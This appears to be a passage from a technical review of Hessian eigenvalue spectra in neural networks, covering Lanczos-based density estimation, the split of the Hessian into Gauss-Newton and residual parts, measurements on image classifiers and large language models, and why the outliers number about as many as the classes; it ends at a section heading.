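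Suppose a matrix has 999 eigenvalues equal to 0 and one equal to 10, and the starting vector overlaps equally with all 1,000 eigenvectors. After two steps, T has diagonal entries 0.01 and 9.99 and off-diagonal entries 0.316. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 10, with weights 0.999 and 0.001, so two matrix-vector products are enough to recover the whole spectrum.

With an actual random vector, the overlaps are unequal. The nodes would still be 0 and 10, but the outlier's weight would be unreliable. In one draw out of ten, it would be less than 0.004 times or more than 3.8 times its correct value. A single run therefore gives an outlier's location much more reliably than the number of eigenvalues there. In the bulk, the differences in overlap average out over millions of eigenvectors. When Granziol and colleagues repeated their VGG-16 measurement with a second random vector, the largest eigenvalue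 moved only from 6.8885 to 6.8891 and the smallest from −0.0455 to −0.0456.

### Accuracy and cost

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on a network small enough to compute the spectrum exactly, with one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,910 parameters, using 1,000 MNIST images. They used 90 Lanczos steps, 10 random vectors and bumps with variance σ² = 10⁻⁵. The area between the estimated and exact smoothed densities (the L1 error) was about 0.0012, out of a maximum of 2. For a fixed starting vector, 80 steps were enough to match the exact smoothed curve to about 10⁻¹⁴, so nearly all of the error came from the random choice of vectors.

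The L1 error is not very sensitive to the outliers, however. If ten of the 15,910 eigenvalues are outliers, they make up 0.06% of the spectrum, and an estimate that misplaced only those ten would have an L1 error of about 0.0013. A separate plot of the range above 0.4 is better evidence, because the estimated curve also showed the outliers there.

Methods that approximate each bump with a fixed polynomial did much worse. Ghorbani and colleagues tried Chebyshev polynomials with the same number of products and the same σ², and found that artefacts obscured almost all the detail of the spectrum. They also found that even degree 500 was too low for bumps this narrow. Papyan also tried a polynomial method and found it "temperamental and problematic".

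Almost all of the computing time goes to the products, each of which requires a pass through the full training set. For ResNet-18, which has over 11 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet, 90 steps from one random vector took about 20 hours, half as long as training the network. Ten random vectors would therefore take about as long as five training runs. The largest network measured, Inception V3, has 27 million parameters and took about three days.

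Every product must also use the same matrix, but dropout, which switches off random units, and random cropping of images change the loss from one pass to the next. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore removed all randomness from the computation. Papyan trained without random flips and crops and replaced dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer using statistics of the batch.

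### A cheaper variant, and the removal of outliers

In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is automatically perpendicular to all but the last two, so only its components along those two need to be removed. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property. Ghorbani and colleagues restored it by re-orthogonalisation, which means storing every vector and removing the new vector's components along all the earlier ones at each step. For VGG11, 90 stored vectors take up about 10 gigabytes.

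Papyan left out re-orthogonalisation and stored only three vectors, so that each computation fitted on one GPU. The standard settings were 128 steps and a single random vector. He estimated that re-orthogonalisation multiplies the running time by the number of steps, but this is too pessimistic. Re-orthogonalisation works on the stored vectors, not the training examples, so it takes little time compared with the products, and Ghorbani and colleagues call the extra time negligible.

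Without re-orthogonalisation, the algorithm can find the same eigenvalue again and list it as a new node, known as a ghost. Papyan found that ghosts did no other harm, and his estimate still matched the exact spectrum of a synthetic 2,000 × 2,000 matrix with three planted outliers. But a ghost next to an outlier can look like another outlier, which matters when checking whether a network has as many outliers as classes. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, saw several ghosts within only 25 steps on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A node's weight sometimes shows that it is a ghost. One suspect node had a weight of about 10⁻²⁷, whereas a single eigenvalue of that model should have a weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

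Papyan's other change was to remove the outliers before estimating the bulk, which is called deflation. It uses subspace iteration, which starts with C random vectors, one for each class. Each round multiplies the vectors by the matrix and makes the results perpendicular. After many rounds, the vectors line up with the C eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Subtracting λvvᵀ from the matrix for each of these eigenvectors v, with eigenvalue λ, sets their eigenvalues to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Lanczos then runs on the resulting matrix. With ten classes and 128 rounds, deflation takes 1,280 extra matrix-vector products, ten times as many as the Lanczos run.

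Deflation shows the bulk in finer detail because Papyan's bump width is a fixed fraction of the range of the spectrum, about 0.3% with his settings. If the eigenvalues run from 0 to 10, the width is about 0.03. If removing the outliers leaves a range from 0 to 0.4, the width falls to about 0.001. However, one has to choose the number of outliers in advance. If it is too low, some outliers stay in the plot of the bulk, and if it is too high, the top of the bulk disappears. The published procedure also records every removed eigenvalue as positive. This is harmless in an image classifier whose outliers are all positive, but it would double a large negative eigenvalue instead of removing it.

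### What a spectrum plot can hide

Smoothing with variance 10⁻⁵ gives every bump a standard deviation of about 0.003. Eigenvalues closer to zero than that merge into a single peak. In the small MNIST networks of 2017, the most negative eigenvalue in the plots was about −0.00007, so at this width every negative eigenvalue would merge into the central peak. Conversely, eigenvalues that are exactly zero produce a peak with half its area below zero. A smoothed plot therefore cannot separate the exact zeros of G from small eigenvalues contributed by E.

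Granziol and colleagues plotted the Lanczos nodes and weights without smoothing, because smoothing changes the averages of powers of λ that Lanczos reproduces. Smoothing with variance σ² raises the mean squared eigenvalue by σ². For their VGG-16, a variance of 10⁻⁵ would add 153 to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, while the four largest eigenvalues (6.88 and three near 2.29) contribute only about 63.

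Bare nodes are also ambiguous near zero, because one node can represent millions of eigenvalues that may not all share its sign. In the VGG-16 Hessian, about 37% of the weight was at negative values, but nearly all of it belonged to one node at −0.0003. Without that node, the figure was 0.05%. To estimate how many eigenvalues are zero, *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) adds up the weights of the two nodes closest to zero. This avoids choosing σ, but also counts as zero any small nonzero eigenvalues those nodes represent.

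To see more detail near zero, Papyan estimated the density of log |λ|, using 2,048 steps instead of 128. Some of the resulting plots showed a gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which he attributed to too few steps. A gap in an estimated spectrum is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the true spectrum unless it persists as the number of steps grows.

Lanczos can also miss outliers because it spreads its m nodes over the whole spectrum, whereas many users believed it returned the m largest eigenvalues. Granziol and colleagues built a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a peak at zero, a bulk, and outliers on both sides. After five steps, the nodes included the largest and smallest eigenvalues but none near the outliers at about 20 and 30, and only one of the negative outliers appeared. After 30 steps, even the shape of the bulk was accurate.

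The number of steps also limits how many outliers can appear separately, so a run of 90 steps cannot show 100 outliers for a problem with 100 classes. Even an outlier with its own node may be invisible in a plot. In a network with ten million parameters, one eigenvalue is a ten-millionth of the spectrum, so its bump is about ten million times lower than the central peak and shows up only on a logarithmic axis.

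*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, near zero, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. With 10 steps, the limit is 1% of λ₁. With 90 steps and λ₁ = 10, it is about 0.001, so the smoothing and the number of steps blur the spectrum to a similar degree in the work of Ghorbani and colleagues.

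### Language models, 2025–2026

For language models with tens of billions of parameters, computing even one Hessian-vector product is difficult. The parameters are spread over many GPUs, and the standard software for this discards information that the second backward pass needs. Granziol instead used a slower arrangement that places whole layers on different GPUs. He measured a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, using 10 steps from one random vector with no re-orthogonalisation. Each product took about 24 GPU-hours.

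On text from Wikipedia (the WikiText dataset), one node at 0.0145 carried practically all the weight. The other nine, with a combined weight below 10⁻⁹, ranged from −82,222 to 21,408. On a 1% sample of a news dataset, the range was similar and the central node was at about 0.000001. Granziol compared that number with the relative rounding error of single precision, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and left open whether the bulk is exactly zero or merely very flat. The measurement is much coarser than this comparison suggests. Rounding errors in Lanczos can reach the largest eigenvalue times 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.01 here, and by the rule of thumb, ten steps cannot resolve anything smaller than about 800. The central node therefore shows only that nearly every eigenvalue is tiny compared with the extremes.

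The large negative values are surprising because the eigenvalues of largest magnitude in trained image classifiers are positive. G has no negative eigenvalues, so if the measurement is right, E has an eigenvalue of −82,222 or lower, nearly four times the size of the largest positive node. The choice of text may partly explain this. Granziol also measured Pythia-12B, a model whose training data is public. On text from its training set, the negative eigenvalues disappeared when he used a larger sample. On Wikipedia text outside that set, a larger sample shrank them but did not remove them. Small samples add noise to the Hessian, which pushes the extreme eigenvalues outwards in both directions.

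Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, replaced the second backward pass with a difference of two gradients, much as LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter had done for small networks:

Hess v ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

This needs only two ordinary gradient computations, works with standard software, and was about four times faster on a 32-billion-parameter model. The result depends on the step size ε. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors are larger than the difference being measured. The error analysis put the best ε for single precision at about 0.001 to 0.01. In tests on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, however, outliers appeared only for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

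Granziol and Juarev used ε = 0.0001 to estimate a spectral density for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They ran 10 steps without re-orthogonalisation on WikiText passages of 64 tokens. Very large negative eigenvalues appeared again. They took these as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, since its loss would still fall steeply in some directions. They called the plot "only indicative" because they did not know what data the model was trained on and lacked the resources to repeat the measurement with samples of different sizes. The short passages are another reason for caution, since the model normally predicts words from much longer contexts.

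Meterez and colleagues instead measured a small model in great detail. They trained a transformer with 168 million parameters, including embeddings, and ran the spectrum calculation for 1,200 steps with full re-orthogonalisation. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. Without re-orthogonalisation, the calculation lost accuracy after about 100 steps. Estimates from 10 million and 100 million tokens agreed closely, so sampling noise was not a serious problem at this size.

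| Work | Largest network | Steps | Re-orthogonalised | Matrices measured | Finest detail, as a fraction of λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 27 million parameters | 90 | yes | Hess | 1/8,100 |
| Papyan | 28 million | 128 | no | Hess, G, E | 1/16,384 |
| Granziol | 70 billion | 10 | no | Hess | 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | 120 billion | 10 | no | Hess | 1/100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | yes | Hess, G | 1/1,440,000 |

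The last column applies the rule of thumb and is a best case for the runs without re-orthogonalisation.

Meterez and colleagues measured G and the full Hessian separately, and their largest eigenvalues agreed throughout training. The spectrum often split into a head and a long tail. The number of eigenvalues in the head matched the vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens, which are the classes a language model chooses between. This count comes from the weights of the nodes, because 1,200 nodes are too few to resolve 8,192 eigenvalues individually.

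In the tail, the i-th largest eigenvalue fell roughly as i^(−0.96) for G and i^(−0.65) for the Hessian. The Hessian's slower decline is consistent with E contributing many small eigenvalues, but this evidence is indirect. The error bands were also wider for the Hessian, because Lanczos has to resolve large eigenvalues at both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the tail. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which are direct evidence of E.

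Other 2026 work on language models measures only one of the two matrices. *WinQ* (2026), which is about training models to work at low numerical precision, applies stochastic Lanczos quadrature to the full Hessian. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures the spectrum of G in a transformer. None of these language-model studies ran Lanczos on E, although for a model the size of the one Meterez and colleagues trained, doing so would need only one extra product with G and a subtraction at each step.

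## Attributing the outliers to G and the bulk to E, 2018–2019

The attribution is supported by separate spectra of G and E, which Papyan measured in image classifiers. He trained the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet-18 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the training set from 10 to 5,000 examples per class. For each size he tried 100 initial learning rates and kept the one with the lowest final test error. He trained for 200 or 350 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold twice during training.

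He then estimated the spectra of Hess, G and E twice, once averaged over training examples and once over test examples. The test Hessian describes the curvature, at the trained weights, of the loss on images not used in training. Training does not minimise that loss, so the test Hessian need not look like the Hessian at a minimum.

The Hessian of VGG11 had a bulk and outliers on all four datasets, for both training and test data, with about as many outliers as classes. Some training Hessians still had negative eigenvalues after hundreds of passes through the data, which makes stopping too early a less likely explanation for such eigenvalues.

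### The evidence for each half

The most detailed comparison used VGG11 trained on 5,000 MNIST digits per class. In both the training and test spectra, the outliers of Hess also appeared in G at about the same positions, and E had no outliers.

For the bulk, Papyan removed the outliers from Hess and G and enlarged what was left. On training data, the bulk of G was much narrower than the bulk of Hess, while E followed Hess closely, including in the upper tail, where the largest eigenvalues of the bulk lie. On test data, the bulk of G was comparable in size to the other two, and the upper tail of Hess came from G. His conclusion is therefore that E accounts for most of the bulk, not all of it. (The negative side of the bulk needs no measurement, since only E can produce negative eigenvalues.)

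Papyan did not explain why training and test data differ. The softmax weights alone can't be the reason, because they make G smaller relative to E on examples that the network gets wrong. Test sets contain more of these examples, so the weights should make G relatively smaller on test data, not larger.

The enlarged plots cover one network on one dataset. A second set of plots, for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, compares the three training spectra at several training-set sizes and stages of training. E was never negligible compared with G, and late in training G could become negligible compared with E.

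This contradicts Sagun and colleagues' argument for dropping E. Either the argument's assumptions about the slopes of the loss fail, or the contributions to E do not fully cancel because the training set is finite. The average of 50,000 independent contributions with mean zero is still about 1/224 of their typical size, which may be tiny compared with the outliers but large compared with the bulk of G. Papyan's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

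### The tail of E

Papyan examined the shape of E's spectrum most closely on test data, for VGG11 trained on 1,351 MNIST digits per class. The spectrum was almost symmetric about zero. On logarithmic axes, part of each half was nearly straight, which means the density there follows a power law. The fitted density was proportional to |λ|^(−2.7), so it falls about 500-fold for each tenfold increase in |λ|.

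A second estimate, calculated from the density of log |λ| and converted back, gave an exponent of −2.2. The two exponents should agree, so the gap between them is a better guide to the uncertainty than each fit's R² of 0.99. A straight stretch on logarithmic axes is fairly weak evidence for an exact power law, because other heavy-tailed distributions look similar over a limited range.

Even so, the tail is hard to reconcile with the two standard laws of random-matrix theory:

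- The semicircle law applies to large symmetric matrices with independent random entries of equal variance. Their eigenvalue density is proportional to √(R² − λ²) and is zero beyond the radius R.
- The Marchenko–Pastur law applies to sample covariance matrices of independent data. Its density also ends at sharp edges, and it has no negative eigenvalues.

The semicircle is symmetric, like the spectrum of E, but lacks its tail. The Marchenko–Pastur law lacks both features. Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri had assumed laws of this kind in their 2017 theory of the Hessian. Papyan writes that they modelled E as a Wishart matrix, which leads to the Marchenko–Pastur law. This looks like a slip, because E has negative eigenvalues and a Wishart matrix cannot have them. They modelled E as a Wigner matrix, which leads to the semicircle.

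In a heavy tail with exponent −2.7, each tenfold range of |λ| contributes about twice as much to the sum of squared eigenvalues as the range below it. With an exponent of −2.2, it contributes about six times as much. A semicircle with the same sum of squares would therefore give the wrong extent for the spectrum of E, and that extent determines whether E's eigenvalues can obscure an outlier.

### What a gap in G guarantees

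Weyl's inequality is enough to justify attributing the outliers to G. Suppose G has k eigenvalues of at least a, its other eigenvalues are at most b, and the largest absolute eigenvalue of E is ε. Adding E shifts each eigenvalue by at most ε, so if a − b > 2ε, the top k eigenvalues of G + E remain separated from the rest, whatever the eigenvectors of E are.

For example, let G have outliers at 10 and 8 and no other eigenvalue above 0.1, and let the eigenvalues of E lie between −1 and 1. Hess then has exactly two eigenvalues of 7 or more, and all the others are at most 1.1. Most of the curvature in the two outlier directions also comes from G. If v is a unit eigenvector for one of these outliers, its eigenvalue is vᵀGv + vᵀEv. The second term is at most 1, so G contributes at least six-sevenths of the eigenvalue. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the plane spanned by the two outlier eigenvectors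 of Hess is within about 8 degrees of the corresponding plane for G.

The bulk has no comparable guarantee. In the next table, G has one nonzero eigenvalue, 10, along the first of three directions. E has eigenvalues ±1 and 0 in the first two rows and ±6 and 0 in the last two, but it acts in different directions in the two rows of each pair.

| Nonzero entries of E | Eigenvalues of E | Eigenvalues of Hess |
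|---|---|---|
| 1, linking directions 1 and 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 10.10, 0, −0.10 |
| 1, linking directions 2 and 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 10, 1, −1 |
| −6 on direction 1, 6 on direction 2 | 6, 0, −6 | 6, 4, 0 |
| 6, linking directions 2 and 3 | 6, 0, −6 | 10, 6, −6 |

In the first two rows, the condition for the gap holds, and the outlier stays near 10. The other two eigenvalues match those of E in the second row, but in the first row G cancels nearly all the negative curvature. In the third row, the condition fails, and the largest eigenvalue of Hess belongs to a direction where G is zero. The last row has the same two spectra as the third, but the eigenvalue 10 remains.

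A different argument, which relies on counting and needs no measurements, covers most of the bulk. Adding a matrix of rank r changes the number of eigenvalues above any threshold by at most r. With 50,000 training images in 10 classes, G has rank at most 450,000, or 1.6% of VGG11's 28 million parameters. The share of eigenvalues above any given value therefore differs between Hess and E by at most 1.6 percentage points. With the 10,000 MNIST test images instead, the limit is 0.3 points.

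The measured agreement between Hess and E is informative only in the tails, where the counting argument does not already guarantee it. The tails can contain less than 1% of the eigenvalues and still dominate a logarithmic plot, and there the training and test spectra gave different results. "The bulk comes from E" is a weaker claim than "the outliers come from G", mainly because it follows partly from having many more parameters than examples, and the rest depends on the data. It also describes the distribution of the bulk, not its individual eigenvalues. Dividing a single bulk eigenvalue between G and E would require finding its eigenvector v and computing vᵀGv and vᵀEv, but Papyan compared only the spectra.

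He noticed that the eigenvalues of Hess and G interlaced (alternated in order) in the upper tail of the test spectra. He compared this with Cauchy's interlacing theorem, but that theorem relates a symmetric matrix to a smaller one made by deleting matching rows and columns, so it does not apply directly to G and G + E.

### A limit in which the two spectra combine exactly

The second row of the table covers the case GE = 0, in which each matrix acts only in directions where the other is zero. The nonzero eigenvalues of Hess are then those of G together with those of E. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019) proved in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* that very wide networks approach this case. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with smooth activations on a fixed dataset. As the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, GE goes to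 zero, both at the start and during training.

In the same limit, the largest eigenvalue of E goes to zero, but the sum of its squared eigenvalues stays finite. This is possible because the number of nonzero eigenvalues grows as they shrink. For example, 10,000 eigenvalues of size 0.01 have a sum of squares of 1, and so do a million of size 0.001. E therefore produces a bulk and no outliers, as in Papyan's measurements. G can also contribute small eigenvalues, so the theorem does not show that the whole bulk comes from E.

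Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on 256 reduced MNIST images. In networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, the sums of λ, λ², λ³ and λ⁴, averaged over 250 random starting points, closely matched the predictions. In a network with layers of 1,000 units, they computed the curvature of G and E along the top 20 eigenvectors of each matrix and found that directions with large curvature in one had small curvature in the other.

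In this theory, the spectrum of E need not be symmetric about zero, because smooth activations give E a nonzero trace. At random initialization, the expected trace was positive for a smoothed ReLU but could be negative for an arctangent activation.

The main limitation is that this kind of infinitely wide network does not learn new features. The gradients of its outputs stay fixed during training, so it behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters. Jacot and colleagues also considered a scaling that allows features to change. It divides the outputs by the square root of the width and increases the learning rate in proportion to the width. This makes E larger relative to G by a factor of the square root of the width, so E dominates the sum of squared eigenvalues at the start of training. They suggested that this dominance may be characteristic of feature learning, but they did not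 prove that GE vanishes under this scaling or describe the spectrum during training.

### When E hides the outliers

Vysogorets and colleagues studied how large G has to be for its outliers to show. They started from the "Goldilocks zone", a range of initial weight sizes in which Fort and Scherlis found in 2019 that the Hessian has an unusual excess of positive curvature. This excess is measured as the trace divided by the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues. It is zero for a symmetric spectrum and largest when all the eigenvalues are equal and positive. In a plain ReLU network, E adds nothing to the trace but usually adds to the sum of squares, so the excess falls as E grows relative to G.

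They rescaled the initial weights of a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and computed G, E and Hess within random 50-dimensional subspaces. The excess was large where the largest eigenvalue of G was at least about as large as that of E in absolute value. Elsewhere, the outliers of G fell within the bulk of E. G was too small at both extremes of weight scale, because small weights shrink it faster than E and large weights saturate the softmax.

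Outliers of G can remain visible in the Hessian under a looser condition than Weyl's, which requires the gap in G to be more than twice the largest eigenvalue of E. Weyl's inequality has to cover the worst case, in which E directly cancels the outlier. If E is instead a random matrix whose spectrum is a semicircle of radius R and whose eigenvectors are unrelated to G's, an isolated eigenvalue g of G remains visible whenever g exceeds R/2. It appears in the Hessian at g + R²/(4g). With g = 10 and R = 12, it is at 13.6, outside the semicircle, even though R is larger than g. With g = 10 and R = 25, it disappears into the bulk. Random-matrix theorists call the sudden change at g = R/2 the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The exact threshold would be different for a matrix with a heavy tail like the one Papyan measured.

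The size of the initial weights does not by itself determine how visible the outliers are. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the logits by α^L, where L is the number of layers. Dividing the logits by α^L before the softmax restores the original probabilities, and the Hessian is then the original one divided by α². The relative sizes of G and E are unchanged, and so is the visibility of the outliers. Vysogorets and colleagues also found that the zone did not always predict whether a network would train well. In one convolutional network, a slight increase in the initial weights ruined training even though the network started well inside the zone.

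### Neglecting E after 2018

Researchers continued to replace Hess with G after Papyan's result, and in some cases the replacement is exact. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) looks for directions in which a trained network can move without changing its outputs. Its loss is the squared distance between the network's current and original outputs. At the starting point this distance is zero for every example, so E is zero and Hess equals G, regardless of the network's curvature.

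In other cases, dropping E helps for reasons unrelated to how closely G approximates Hess. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of Hess, so it steps uphill along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. G has no negative eigenvalues, so descent using G avoids this problem. *Error whitening* (2026) notes that such descent has repeatedly outperformed Newton's method, and argues that G should be understood in its own right and not only as an approximation to Hess. The success of an optimiser that uses G is therefore not evidence that E is small.

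Adding small random noise to the weights during training raises the expected loss in proportion to the trace of Hess, so it penalises curvature. Bishop's influential 1995 analysis of training noise dropped E and kept only G, because E is zero at a perfect fit. Dauphin and colleagues tested this omission, which theorists had not checked, by comparing weight noise with two explicit penalties, one on the trace of Hess and one on the trace of G. Penalising G alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%, whereas weight noise and the penalty on Hess gave little improvement.

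The experimental setup complicates the comparison. In a plain ReLU network, E has zero trace, so the two explicit penalties should be the same on average. But the residual networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, so this argument does not directly apply to them. The penalty on Hess was also estimated from a single random vector per step, which adds noise from E even if its trace is zero, although using two vectors did not change the result.

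The finding also seems to conflict with their earlier tests, in which gradient penalties worked only if E contained the second derivative of the activation function. They reconciled the two results by distinguishing between using the information in E and shrinking E. The gradient of the penalty on G includes second derivatives of the logits, so each step still uses the kind of information E contains, but the penalty does not push E itself towards zero.

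Another experiment supports the claim that the form of E matters. Dauphin and colleagues used a family of activations running from GELU to ReLU, with the second derivative concentrated in a narrower spike around zero as the activations approach ReLU. Ordinary training was equally accurate across the family, but training with a gradient penalty got worse as the spike narrowed. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a related method that compares gradients a finite distance apart, worked with both GELU and ReLU. The researchers suggested that a finite step averages over the spikes, whereas a second derivative at a single point usually misses them.

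### Measurements of the relative size of E, 2024–2026

The small eigenvalues of the bulk matter most when a method uses the inverse of Hess, because inversion turns an eigenvalue of 0.01 into 100. Influence functions, for example, use this inverse to estimate how a network's predictions would change if some training examples were removed, without retraining it. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how replacing Hess with G changes these estimates. They trained small tanh networks on 1,617 images of digits, then retrained them thousands of times on subsets of the data to find the true effects of removing examples.

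They measured the relative size of E by dividing the Frobenius norm of Hess − G by that of Hess. The Frobenius norm here is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared eigenvalues. The ratio fell sharply during training and then levelled off. It rose as the number of hidden layers increased from one to eight, while width made little difference.

Practical influence methods drop E, ignore interactions between layers, and simplify the matrix within each layer. Hong and colleagues calculated how much of the total inaccuracy each approximation caused in a network with eight hidden layers. The next table gives the shares due to dropping E. Matrix error measures how far the approximate inverse is from undoing multiplication by Hess, and influence accuracy is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

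| Passes through the data | Share of matrix error | Share of lost influence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5% | 72% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 5% |

After 10 passes, dropping E caused very little of the matrix error but most of the loss in accuracy. E can therefore matter even when the overall error is small. The networks were tiny, and the calculation discarded all eigenvalues below 0.0001 in absolute value. Hong and colleagues did not test how much that cutoff mattered. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) keeps E by using the exact Hessian of its training objective, and drops it only for comparison.

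Transformers differ from ReLU networks in where E appears. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the Hessian of a self-attention layer, which combines information from different positions in a text. The layer's query and key weights determine how much each position draws on the others, and its value weights determine what each position receives. The block of E for the value weights alone is zero, as in a ReLU network. The blocks for the query weights and the key weights are nonzero because the softmax inside the layer is curved, and they become zero if a linear function replaces it.

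Ormaniec and colleagues checked the result in a single GPT-2 block at its initial weights, using a digit-addition task and cross-entropy loss. They varied the scale σ of the input vectors. In theory, the query block of G grows as σ⁶ and that of E as σ⁵. The query block of the full Hessian grew as σ⁵, so E dominated it. The value block grew as σ², matching G. Entries in the query block were about a hundred times smaller than those in the value block, so E can dominate a block without producing the largest entries of the Hessian. Methods that assume each layer's block of the Hessian equals that of G, which is justified for ReLU networks, would therefore get the query and key blocks wrong.

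## Why the outliers number about as many as the classes, 2019–2020

Results from small networks in 2016–2017 had already suggested that a ten-class problem has about ten outliers. If the outliers come from G, something in G must explain that number. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers*, traced it to averages that remain in G because G is a second moment, which, unlike a covariance, is computed without subtracting the mean.

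A set of vectors with mean μ and covariance S has second moment S + μμᵀ. The term μμᵀ has a single nonzero eigenvalue, |μ|², along μ. If |μ|² is much larger than every eigenvalue of S, the second moment has one outlier. Inputs with a nonzero mean produced the isolated eigenvalue in Le Cun, Kanter and Solla's linear unit in this way. If the vectors fall into ten groups with different means, up to ten outliers can appear.

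### The vectors inside G

To find the groups, Papyan wrote G as a sum of outer products. Under softmax cross-entropy, an example i of class c contributes one vector for each logit c′:

δ(i, c, c′) = √p_c′ · (∇z_c′ − ∑ p_k ∇z_k)

The bracket is the gradient of logit c′ minus the mean of the example's logit gradients, with each gradient weighted by its predicted probability. It is the negative of the gradient the loss would have if the example's label were c′. G is the sum of δδᵀ over all examples and logits, divided by the number of examples.

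The group mean δ(c, c′) is the average over the examples with c and c′ fixed. With ten classes there are 100 groups, and one contains the vectors for images of cats and the logit for dogs. A class's cluster centre, δ(c), is the average of its group means over the nine wrong logits. For a wrong logit, each vector is the sum of its cluster centre, its group's deviation from that centre, and its own deviation from the group mean. If the classes are equally large, the cross terms cancel and G = G₀ + G₁ + G₂ + G₃.

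| Part | Definition | Highest possible rank | Role in the spectrum of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | (C − 1) × average of δ(c)δ(c)ᵀ | C | the large outliers |
| G₂ | (C − 1) × average covariance of the group means around their cluster centre | C(C − 2) | a smaller group of eigenvalues |
| G₃ | sum of the covariances within the C² groups, divided by C | n(C − 1) | the bulk of G |
| G₀ | average of δ(c, c)δ(c, c)ᵀ | C | negligible after training |

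With ten classes, G₁ can therefore contribute up to 10 eigenvalues and G₂ up to 80. Papyan usually rounds the second count to C(C − 1) or C².

He kept the vectors with c′ = c separate because they are multiples of the ordinary loss gradients, whose averages are small once the network fits the data. But G₀ and G₁ are related. For each example, the vectors √p_c′ δ(i, c, c′) sum to zero over the logits. Suppose every example has probability 1 − α for its own class, with α divided equally among the others. Then δ(c) points along the average loss gradient of class c, and G₁ is (1 − α)/α times G₀. At 99% confidence, G₁ acts in the same directions as G₀ and is 99 times as large.

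### Three classes by hand

With three classes, G₁ = 2 · Ave(δδᵀ), which is two-thirds of the sum of three outer products. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, each is an eigenvector with eigenvalue equal to two-thirds of its squared length. Squared lengths of 3, 2 and 1 therefore give outliers of 2, 1.33 and 0.67.

Now suppose the centres have length one and lie in a plane at 120° to each other. They add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third. For any direction in the plane, the squared cosines of its angles with the three centres add up to 1.5. The eigenvalues are therefore 1, 1 and 0, so there are two outliers.

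C classes thus give C outliers if the centres are linearly independent, and C − 1 if they add up to zero. In the equal-confidence case above, the centres are proportional to the class gradients, so they add up to zero wherever the gradient of the loss is zero. Papyan's networks used weight decay, which penalises large weights. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the original loss balances the gradient of the penalty and need not be zero, so the Cth outlier can remain.

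The number of visible outliers also depends on how far the bulk extends and how the outliers are counted. In the perpendicular example, a bulk that extended to 0.8 would hide the eigenvalue at 0.67 and leave two outliers. For a tanh network with five clusters of data, Sagun and colleagues counted 2 outliers using the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues and 17 using the largest ratio. A difference of one between two papers' outlier counts may therefore mean very little.

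### Subtracting the averages

Papyan compared the eigenvalues of G₁ with those of G in VGG11, ResNet18 and DenseNet40. He trained each network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, at 20 training-set sizes per dataset. He did not need a large eigenvalue computation for G₁, because its nonzero eigenvalues can be found from the C × C matrix of dot products between the centres.

The C eigenvalues of G₁ were slightly below the C largest eigenvalues of G. They cannot be above them, because the other three parts of G have no negative eigenvalues, so adding those parts to G₁ cannot lower its eigenvalues. Adding the remaining averages (G₀ and G₂) usually made little difference, so most of the gap came from the variation within groups, G₃.

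In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan tested this explanation by subtracting one part of the decomposition at a time. He used VGG11, trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class, and a version of the decomposition that weights the averages by the predicted probabilities. When he subtracted the class-centre matrix, the outliers of G disappeared. This result is not circular, because the class-centre matrix is built from averages without using the eigenvectors. Subtracting the top ten eigenvectors would remove ten outliers from any matrix.

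The test of the bulk is less informative. Subtracting the within-group part removed the main bulk, but this was inevitable because the remaining averages have at most 90 nonzero eigenvalues in total, while G can have up to 12,240 with 1,360 images.

Subtracting the counterpart of G₂ removed a small group of eigenvalues that lay below the main bulk. Papyan (2020) nevertheless draws the typical spectrum with this group above the bulk, as a "mini-bulk" of secondary outliers. He found it there in the last layer of a fully connected network trained on MNIST. The C large outliers are therefore a more reliable part of the pattern than the roughly C² smaller eigenvalues, which may or may not be outliers.

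### Gradients as products of features and errors

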